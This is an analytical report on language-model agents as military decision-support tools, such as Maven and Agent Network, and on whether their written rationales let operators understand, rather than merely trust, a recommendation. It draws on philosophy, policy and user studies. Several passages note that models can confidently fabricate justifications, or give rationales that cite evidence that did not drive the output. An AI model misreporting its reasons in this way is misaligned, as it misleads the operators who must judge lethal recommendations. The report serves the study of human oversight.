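# Whether Language-Model Explanations Give Military Operators Enough Understanding to Exercise Judgment

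## How language-model agents advise operators, and what military rules ask of the human

Large language models are the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language-model agent is one of these models set up to plan steps, use databases and other tools, and return a result or a recommendation. Armed forces, most visibly those of the United States, have begun to use such agents as decision-support systems, which inform or recommend decisions that a human then makes. That human, the operator, may be an intelligence analyst, a member of a targeting staff or a commander.

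The agent recommends an action in text, gives reasons, and often adds sources and a confidence level. Military rules in the United States and elsewhere require people to exercise judgment over the use of force, and judging a recommendation is hard without some understanding of why the agent made it. Trust is different from understanding, since an officer can trust advice she does not understand.

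### From a request to a recommendation

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* defines agents as software entities that perform tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a review of the technology's status in the US military, emphasises independence, describing agents that analyse data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention.

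A language model only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers often call a harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's text.

An officer might type a request for likely rocket stores near a river crossing. The harness places the request in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. The context also holds standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a search over intelligence reports and a query function for a database of known sites. The model typically writes a short plan first. It then writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, such as a database query. The harness recognises the format, runs the query and pastes the result into the context. The model continues with another call or a changed plan, and this loop may repeat three times or three hundred before the model produces a final answer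 instead of a call.

Anything in the context can affect the final answer, and the operator never sees most of it. A single field in a database record returned on the fourth pass can change the answer. The wording of a search also matters, because any report the search misses is left out of the context. In long runs, some harnesses replace earlier results with a summary to save space, and when several agents work in sequence, the last may receive only the others' summaries.

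What appears on the operator's screen is the end of this process. Products differ, but a full answer has four parts:

- a recommendation, such as striking a site or keeping it under watch
- a rationale, the text in which the agent gives its reasons
- citations, usually links to the reports that the rationale draws on
- a confidence level, in words or as a percentage

Unless the developers have built a special mechanism, the model produces all four in the same way, as text that follows from its context. The rationale is therefore generated text, not a log of the run. A harness can keep a separate log of every query and result, but this is often very long, and the product's design determines whether an operator can open it. The model may also produce intermediate text before its answer, known as its chain of thought. Some products display this text, while others summarise or hide it.

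*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed military decision-support systems on offer at the time. Some early demonstrations showed an all-purpose assistant that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Probasco and colleagues expected operators to use such a tool for tasks nobody had tested it on, partly because a conversational interface encourages people to treat it like a human companion. A report on the same subject from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

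### Where such agents are in use

The best-documented platform is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Much of it does not involve language models. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform puts many streams of intelligence on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same interface.

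A further Palantir layer adds language models. One of its tools, Maven Agent Studio, gives users interactive assistants with access to their organisation's information and tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, has said the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, pick out patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions and received proposed courses of action, but CSIS notes that the scenario illustrated planned features, not fielded ones.

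*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Neither figure measures the use of language models, because a Maven user may never open an assistant, and a strike that Maven helped to organise may have begun with a yellow box or a human analyst.

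The evidence for language models' role in that war is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their source is the *Washington Post*, not an official statement. CSIS presents it as fact that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in that period, but attributes the use of Claude to press reporting. The claim about Maven is easily confused with the claim about Claude, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, criticises this kind of confusion in coverage of the strikes. None of these accounts establishes whether each proposed target came with a rationale or what the rationale contained, which are the details most relevant to a study of explanations.

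In June 2026 the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, announced a tool closer to the agents described above. Its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Three regional commands are partners in the project, and Palantir is one of the contractors.

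It is unclear how far along Agent Network is. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects", and in August Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed its own July deadline for demonstrating them and had not said what their status was. "Launched" may therefore describe a programme more than a tool in daily use. But an intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that many offices in the department were starting to deploy agents, and that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

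The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) presents the service's own experimental planner, COA-GPT ("COA" for course of action), which its designers hope will cut planning from days or hours to seconds. A separate question is how much time that would leave for reading a rationale.

### What the rules require

The best-known American text is the Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Its central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of judgment fits every situation. Liang (2026), in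 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, as far as public reporting shows. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary asking what would stop a hurried revision from curtailing commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. No new version has been reported. One may exist, but the 2023 wording is the one available to analyse.

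This wording may not cover an agent that only gives advice. The directive covers only weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). An agent that drafts a recommendation for an officer, who then sends an aircraft, seems to be neither a weapon nor part of one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon would have to update its definitions before it could treat the software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Officials nonetheless talk as if the principle applied. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one defense official placed responsibility with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

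The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, apply more broadly, to military AI in general. The Department of Defense also lists consistency with them among the directive's requirements. Under the "traceable" principle, personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates, supported by auditable methods and data sources. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy addresses the operator's position most directly. The United States launched this non-binding text in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It calls for training so that people who use or approve the use of military AI "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations, can make judgments that fit the context, and are less prone to automation bias (following a machine's wrong advice when the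 error was noticeable).

Allies use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, cites "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. At the United Nations in Geneva, a group of government experts has spent years on a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its 2025 draft text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in September of that year 42 states jointly told the group that they supported moving to negotiations based on that draft. The group was due to report to a review conference in 2026. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so an advisory agent is a borderline case, much as it is under the American directive.

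Nearly all of these texts concern understanding what the system can do, where it fails, and how its makers built and tested it. They contain very little about understanding a single recommendation. Likewise, an operator could satisfy the White House memorandum's provisions on AI literacy and controllability before seeing the day's first recommendation. The memorandum orders a curriculum to teach personnel the capabilities and limitations of current AI, and it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes.

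The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 is a partial exception. It would require covered systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", Liang reports. These records would concern individual targets, but keeping them would not ensure that an operator sees them in time. The House committee's version was less detailed and deferred more to the Pentagon.

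The law of armed conflict is the more serious exception. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. (The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.) This duty applies to each attack, but an officer could fulfil it without understanding the agent, for instance by sending a drone to look at the target. The agent's reasons start to matter legally when its text is most of the information the officer has.

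System-level understanding is hard to maintain. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release, and in May the department increased the number of authorised suppliers of such models on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. What an operator has learned about how one model behaves may not apply to its replacement. Officials also acknowledged, in an October report from a congressional watchdog, that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

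### An invented case: the warehouse

The following case is invented, and no real system or strike lies behind it.

A targeting officer asks an agent to find likely rocket stores near a river crossing. The agent recommends striking a particular warehouse and gives a 300-word rationale. It cites lorries arriving after dark, radio traffic from a rocket unit somewhere in the district, and a local source who saw men unloading long crates. Each point links to an intelligence report. All three reports are genuine, and the agent summarises them fairly. The rationale ends with the line "85 per cent confidence".

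The agent also queried a database of known sites, which returned an entry listing the warehouse as a storage site of the rocket unit. The unit moved out more than a year ago and a freight company moved in, but nobody updated the entry. If the entry had been correct and everything else, including the three reports, had been the same, the agent would have recommended further surveillance instead of a strike. The rationale does not mention the entry, and the officer does not know that the agent consulted it.

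She may well meet the standards set out above. If she has taken the training course, knows how often the model erred in testing, and knows that site databases go stale, she might ask when anyone last checked the records on this building. But she would not know from this that the recommendation depends on one of those records, and she would not find out by checking the rationale against its three sources.

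## The difference between understanding a recommendation and trusting it

Whether the officer in the warehouse case "understands" depends on what the word refers to, and there are three candidates:

- the system, meaning when agents of this kind tend to fail
- the recommendation, meaning what this particular output depended on
- the situation, meaning who uses the warehouse and what is inside it

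An operator can understand any one of these without the others. A tester who has run the agent through thousands of cases may understand the system but never have heard of the river crossing. A scout who has watched the warehouse for a week understands the situation but may not know that the agent exists.

Reading a rationale that mentions lorries after dark and long crates helps the officer understand the situation at the warehouse. It can also make her feel that she has learned why the agent recommended a strike. But evidence that there are rockets in the building may not explain what produced the recommendation, and an explanation of what produced it may be poor evidence of rockets.

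### What it takes to understand why

The philosopher of science Jim Woodward addresses a general version of this problem in *Explanation*. He holds that explanations work by conveying "patterns of counterfactual dependence", meaning how the outcome would have differed if the facts in the explanation had been different. In one of his examples, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills dissolve and enter his bloodstream, which is a real causal process, but they don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

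A rationale can fail in the same way. Suppose it cites radio traffic that is genuine and was in the model's context, but the agent would have recommended the strike without that traffic. The rationale then cites evidence that did not influence the recommendation.

Woodward also gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container. Tracing the path of every molecule (about 6 × 10²³ in a mole) would not give the explanation we want of the final pressure. A vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure, and the tracing leaves out the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Similarly, a complete record of a language model's arithmetic probably would not by itself explain a recommendation. Operators cannot follow that arithmetic, but they may still understand the recommendation if they can find out which inputs made a difference to it.

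A person can hear the right explanation and still not understand it. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, discusses a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which a house burns down and the fire chief tells a small boy that faulty wiring was the cause. The boy's belief is true, but Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Grimm also discusses the philosopher Alison Hills, who imagines someone who accepts on authority that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes. This person might have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions.

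Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy might accept the sentence and repeat it to his friends, or he might grasp how the fire and the wiring are related, and so see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts this second way as understanding, though the chief understands much more. Similarly, someone who knows that chopping onions makes her eyes water understands a little, while a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict what would happen with a different vegetable. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and people show it by being able to answer what Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions.

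The warehouse recommendation depends on the lorries, the radio traffic, the local source and the database entry. Correcting only the database entry changes the recommendation from "strike" to "keep watching". An officer who has only read the rationale can at best repeat the evidence from the lorries, the radio traffic and the local source, without knowing what the recommendation would be if one of them were missing.

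If either the lorries or the source would have been enough to produce the recommendation, it changes only when both are removed. Someone who tests one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs on identical inputs can end differently. The recommendation then depends on a fact if removing that fact changes how often the agent recommends a strike, which a single rerun may not reveal.

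### Trust and reliance

A 2004 review of research on trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, measured as the share of recommendations that an operator follows. Operators often show one without the other. A staff officer with forty recommendations to clear before dawn may follow nearly all of them without trusting any. A pilot who fully trusts her navigation system may still check it against a map because her orders require it.

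Trust can also mean several things. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people asking whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A machine can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a targeting system might find and hit vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians standing next to them.

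Wood's main claim is that trust does not require transparency, since people trust colleagues whose minds they cannot inspect. He argues that an opaque system can likewise earn trust as capable and reliable if it works across a great many test conditions, and even as ethical if it holds back whenever targets are unclear. He does not list sincerity, which is hardly relevant to a compass or a missile. But sincerity is relevant to an agent that writes out its reasons, because those reasons may not be the ones that led to its recommendation.

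### Four combinations

A soldier who follows a compass through a forest at night without knowing why the needle points north trusts it without understanding it. Her trust is sound because compasses have a very long record of reliability and the conditions that affect them rarely change. But if she takes her bearing next to an armoured vehicle, the steel pulls the needle and she walks in the wrong direction with the same confidence.

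An operator can also understand a recommendation without trusting it. A logistics officer knows that her route-planning software takes bridge load limits from a pre-war survey, and she can say how the route would change if a particular bridge were down. Because she understands this, she refuses to use the software in a district that artillery has shelled for a month.

An artillery officer may both understand a computer's firing solution and trust it. She knows that the solution depends on range, wind and propellant temperature, she can estimate how far the shell would drift if the wind reading were off, and she relies on the solution when she fires.

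A liaison officer who receives a ranked target list from an ally's unfamiliar system may not know what determines the ranking or have any particular confidence in it. If she passes the list on because her commander wants an answer within the hour, she is relying on a recommendation she neither understands nor trusts.

So a change in an operator's trust is not evidence of whether she understands more or less. A well-written rationale could make the doubtful liaison officer confident in the ranking without helping her understand it any better, while the logistics officer trusts her software less because she understands it.

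### Whether judgment needs explanations

If trust can be sound without understanding, armed forces might be able to do without explanations. They could test the agent thoroughly, train the operator, and let her use it as the soldier uses the compass. Wood (2024) comes close to this view in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair systems, while the people who deploy a system need to predict what it will do.

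Wood's model is the handler of a combat dog. A handler cannot look into the dog's mind, but Wood expects the handler to predict its behaviour much better than an animal psychologist who can explain dogs in general. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, one of which means that Buddy knows there is food nearby. Telling a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic would not help much, because the stranger has no baseline.

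Wood thinks explanations can also do harm. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps highlight the parts of a dog photograph relevant to a classifier's output. The maps are almost identical, but one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Wood also worries that explainability will become a "check box", and that organisations will then see less need for operators who know one system well.

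Much of this is persuasive, but it is a stronger argument against explanations than against understanding. Wood writes that the question is whether we can predict what a system will do "given various inputs", and predicting that is very nearly the same as answering "what if" questions. He and Grimm want the operator to have much the same ability, but Wood doubts she will gain it by reading explanations.

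Operators may also learn little from familiarity with an agent. A handler can usually see or guess what the dog is reacting to, but an operator never sees most of an agent's context. Buddy's owner finds out within a minute whether there was food, while a targeting officer may never find out what was in the warehouse. If she never gets that feedback, long experience could make her more confident without improving her predictions. Buddy also remains the same dog, whereas the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

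Wood's main historical example supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between people and machines, not to opacity, and he is probably right that explaining Aegis's inner workings to the crew would not have saved the airliner. But he also quotes a description of the crew's "overconfidence in the abilities of the system", and such overconfidence is a failure to understand when the system tends to fail.

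Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that commanders of good character and experience can use opaque systems responsibly, but that the default should be not to deploy them. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, a commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all her critical decisions, and only after considering more predictable systems and human subordinates. She must also set limits on the system's use, and she should not deploy it without the "minimal understanding" this requires of how it functions and what mistakes it might make. They describe explainability as a complement to judgment.

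One of their cases shows when practical judgment is enough. An opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat, a human reviews the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The reviewer doesn't need the system to explain its reasons because she can look at the situation herself. The warehouse officer can't do this because the roof hides what is inside. Their rule also has the awkward effect of directing operators towards opaque systems when their own capacity for judgment is about to run short, which is also when they are least able to examine a recommendation. Wood and Rebera could reply that an exhausted commander working alone would do worse. That seems right for intercepting missiles, but less convincing for a strike that could wait until morning.

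Another proposal is to replace explanations with cross-checks between AI systems. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to recommend strategies that no commander can follow, much as the AlphaGo program played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. They think a rationale written afterwards could give commanders an "illusion of understanding". They propose having several independently developed systems work on the same problem, as artillery units compare independently calculated firing solutions. Commanders could then trust a recommendation if the systems agreed on it, and a human would step in if they didn't.

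This would catch errors peculiar to one model, but not errors in something all the models share. Three agents that query the same site database would receive the same stale entry, and their agreement about the warehouse would look like confirmation. Artillery has the same weakness, since two crews given the same wrong grid reference can agree on how to hit it.

### The case for explanations

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes the opposing legal argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), based on three principles of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires an honest and reasonable judgment that a target is military, which is difficult for a commander who does not know the facts behind the output. Proportionality requires her to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and she has lost control of that judgment if an opaque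 system makes it. Precautions in attack require her to verify the target, which Sullivan thinks is hard if she does not know what information led to the recommendation or how the system weighed it.

The argument about verification is weaker than it looks, because a commander who can send a drone to look at the target needs to understand the situation, not the agent. The proportionality argument is stronger, because reconnaissance cannot determine whether an attack is worth the harm. If the agent's output already includes that judgment, the commander has to know what it was based on or make the judgment again herself.

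Sullivan's account of opacity creates a problem for his own conclusion. He writes that neural networks may perform millions of operations for a single output and process information in a way fundamentally unlike human thought, so tracing the operations would not make sense to a person anyway. If understanding required such tracing, no explanation could help, and these models should be kept out of targeting altogether. Woodward's gas example shows how a commander could understand a recommendation without tracing the operations. The commander needs to know only which facts made a difference and how the recommendation would have changed without them.

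*Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025), written from inside the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, is mostly about institutions. Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that armed forces need a clear view of how AI systems work to use them safely, but companies often keep their methods secret. One remedy they suggest is to let trusted government partners audit systems that stay closed to everyone else. Such audits would help armed forces understand a system, but would not show an officer what a given recommendation was based on. The paper leaves open what level and type of explainability the end user requires and can understand in a particular operational and legal context.

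### Whether a good record carries over

Much of the dispute is about how far past reliability supports trust in the next case. A reliability figure is an average over the tested cases, and it can hide large differences between them.

In a hypothetical test, the agent gets 950 of 1,000 recommendations right. The site records are current in 960 of the cases, and the agent is right in 940 of those. In the other 40 the records are stale, and it is right in only 10. The front then moves to a district where half the records are stale. If the unchanged agent does as well as before on each kind of case, its accuracy will fall from 95 per cent to about 61 per cent (half of 940/960 plus half of 10/40).

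An officer who has only the 95 per cent figure gets no warning of this. If she understands that a recommendation rests on a site record, she can ask how old the record is and learn whether the agent gets such cases right 98 per cent of the time or 25 per cent of the time.

How much this matters depends on the task. Wood points out that the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles work mainly from the speed and heading of an incoming object. Testers can vary both across the whole range they expect in combat. A language-model agent can receive any request in any wording, along with whatever its searches return, so testers cannot list all the possible inputs, let alone sample them evenly. A good score at summarising reports is little evidence that an agent can rank targets well, and Probasco and colleagues expected operators to use all-purpose assistants for tasks that nobody had tested.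 An enemy also has an incentive to create situations unlike the tests, for example by parking empty lorries outside a school.

For narrow, repetitive work, past performance may predict future performance well. Operators could come to trust an agent that only copies grid references from standard-format reports much as they trust a compass.

Explanations do not remove the need for testing, because they too have to hold up under new conditions. Lindelauf and Meerveld note that even for a fairly constrained task like object detection, explainability often degrades when the data change. Wood adds in his 2026 article that explanations are useful only if the operator can trust the explanations themselves. An officer who acts on an agent's explanation is relying on the track record of its explanations, which may be much less well known than that of the agent itself.

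### A working standard for "enough"

Official texts give little guidance on how much an operator should understand. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists the lack of clear guidelines on this as one factor that makes commitments to have commanders understand their systems harder to meet. Sullivan observes that NATO's first AI strategy named "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle, but the revised strategy sets no goals for achieving it.

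A workable standard can be built from what both sides of the dispute accept. An operator understands a recommendation well enough to exercise judgment over it if she can do three things:

- say what the recommendation rests on
- predict what would change it
- notice when it is wrong

To say what a recommendation rests on, an operator has to name the inputs that made a difference, including any that the rationale leaves out. This requirement is weak by itself, since the boy in Pritchard's story can say "faulty wiring" without understanding it. An operator who grasps the reason can also predict what the agent would recommend if the inputs were different. The warehouse officer, for example, should be able to say what it would recommend if the local source turned out to be lying, or if the site record were two years old.

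Noticing errors draws on all three kinds of understanding. An officer might spot a mistake because she knows how the agent usually behaves, because she sees that this recommendation relies on a doubtful record, or because a patrol has told her about the freight company. She also has to be selective, because if she doubts everything, she will reject every good recommendation along with the bad ones.

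The standard does not specify the source of these abilities, which might be a rationale, Wood's kind of long familiarity, a log of the agent's searches, or a tool that reruns the agent with one fact changed. The standard also does not require trust, and an operator who meets it may well decide against the agent. How much understanding she needs should vary with the stakes. A rough idea of the agent's sources is enough for a proposal to keep watching a building, because she can reverse that decision tomorrow, but not for a proposal to bomb it.

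The standard does not require knowledge of theory either. A soldier who has trained with a compass may know nothing about magnetism, but she knows that her bearing depends on the needle, that a steel vehicle nearby would shift the needle, and that something is wrong if the river appears on her left when the map puts it on her right.

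## How to measure whether an operator understands

If an evaluator asked the warehouse officer whether she understood why the agent recommended a strike, she would probably say yes, because she has read a clear rationale and checked its three sources. Her answer would be sincere but wrong, and the evaluator could find this out only by giving her a task she might fail, such as predicting what the agent would recommend if somebody corrected the site database.

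### Asking people whether they understand

The cheapest instrument is a questionnaire. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which the US Air Force's research laboratory sponsored, presents an Explanation Satisfaction Scale that measures how well users feel they understand a system. Users rate how strongly they agree, for example, that an explanation has enough detail or seems complete.

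Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones by having eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The warehouse rationale has none of these faults, so it would probably score well.

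People also tend to overrate their grasp of how things work, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again, this time lower. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

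Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Participants played lenders, and a model predicted each applicant's risk of default. The explanations coloured each of the applicant's details red or blue, depending on whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. On a seven-point scale, 107 online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on average after seeing the predictions alone, and at 4.75 after exploring the explanations.

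They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict. They got 2.66 right on average, when guessing would have given 1.86. The test hardly changed their self-ratings, which averaged 4.63 afterwards. The average dropped only after they saw their scores, to 3.64, which was lower than before they read any explanation. Another 40 participants, who worked with a moderator present, lowered their ratings earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write out how the model worked. A targeting officer rarely gets either correction, because nobody scores her understanding and she seldom has to explain the agent.

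Evaluators can't correct self-ratings by lowering them all by a fixed amount, because some are too low already. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier studies in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's test results but lowered their self-rated understanding. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants rated a transparent algorithm easier to understand than one with Shapley explanations, which give each input a share of the credit for the output (4.9 against 4.45). But the Shapley group did better on the test of understanding (1.52 against 1.36). An evaluator who relied on the ratings would have chosen the design that people understood less well.

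Self-ratings do have some value. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand corresponded to how well they understood what it stated outright. The warehouse officer's explanation would not state the database entry, so this finding would not cover it.

Ratings of understanding also tend to rise and fall with ratings of trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants reported more understanding and more trust when charts of a model's behaviour came with generated explanations. An evaluator cannot tell from those ratings alone whether the participants learned anything or merely liked the system better.

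### Predicting what the agent will do

In forward simulation, a person studies some of a system's outputs and then predicts the next ones. Prediction is a better test of understanding because it can be wrong.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this test to 200 people, using abstract line graphs so that nobody could rely on common sense. A simulated AI sorted the graphs into two classes, and a heat map highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined each decision. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback. The highlighting was fully correct for one group and overlapped with the true region by 85, 70 or 55 per cent for the others.

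Participants given fully correct highlighting predicted 69 per cent of the decisions, against 50 per cent for guessing. The groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap predicted 54 and 53 per cent. Yet 40 and 37 per cent of those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of the group with correct explanations. Across all the groups, self-ratings correlated with prediction scores at 0.24 at most. The correlation was somewhat stronger (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, but an operator usually cannot know whether hers are.

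Good predictions don't guarantee that a person understands the AI's reasons either. Of the 23 people in the fully correct group who predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues point out that some of these 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. But an operator who predicts well from a wrong rule could fail without warning when the situation changes.

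An evaluator can guard against this by changing the input and asking the operator to predict what the system would do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

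In the 2023 version of the test, readers could also answer that the explanation didn't give them enough information to tell. That option would be valuable in a military test. The warehouse rationale doesn't mention the site database, so an officer asked what would happen if the database entry were corrected should answer that she can't tell. If she confidently answers "strike", she has a false picture of the agent, which is worse than an incomplete one.

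Hong and Roth (2026) ran a test of this type with a language model's own explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* GPT-4 answered yes/no questions, and 28 volunteers predicted its answers to altered versions of them, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more right answers in 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help users anticipate the model. This is true on average, but the volunteers' confidence grew far more than their accuracy.

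Scores in such a test depend heavily on which changes the evaluator chooses. Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82 per cent of the time on one type of altered question and 36 per cent on another, before they saw any explanation. When the change was slight, they could do well by assuming that the model would repeat its first answer. A military test should therefore include roughly equal numbers of changes that alter the agent's recommendation and changes that don't.

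Nobody can predict a 300-word rationale word for word, so the evaluator can instead ask the operator to predict whether the agent would recommend a strike, more surveillance or neither. Because the agent's output varies from run to run, the evaluator should also run it many times on each altered input and score the operator against what the agent usually recommends.

Many researchers save money by having a second language model make the predictions, but their results conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the predictor models did better when they had explanations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used open-ended prompts, explanations from untrained models did not help. Even a clear result would only show how much information an explanation contains, not how much of it a tired officer takes in. Hong and Roth found that a language model's yes/no predictions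 matched those of their volunteers only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for coin tosses.

Written tests can combine prediction questions with factual and open-ended ones, as *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) does. According to the paper, multiple-choice answers can make understanding look better than it is, because people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. For example, an officer who would never have thought of the site database might well tick it on a list.

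### Freezing an exercise

Researchers who study pilots and air traffic controllers often test them mid-task. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an evaluator freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions about what is around the operator, what it means and what will happen next. The evaluator then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

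*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) draws together 14 systematic reviews of situation awareness measures and concludes that the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is currently the strongest candidate for standard practice. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as its designers intended. Its scores had little or no correlation with people's ratings of their own awareness, which seem to reflect confidence and workload instead.

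The technique can fit into military staff work. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise that paused at two set times each day until every staff member had answered an on-screen questionnaire. Staff who learn the set times can prepare, however, and Moens and colleagues list random timing among the things that protect SAGAT against bias.

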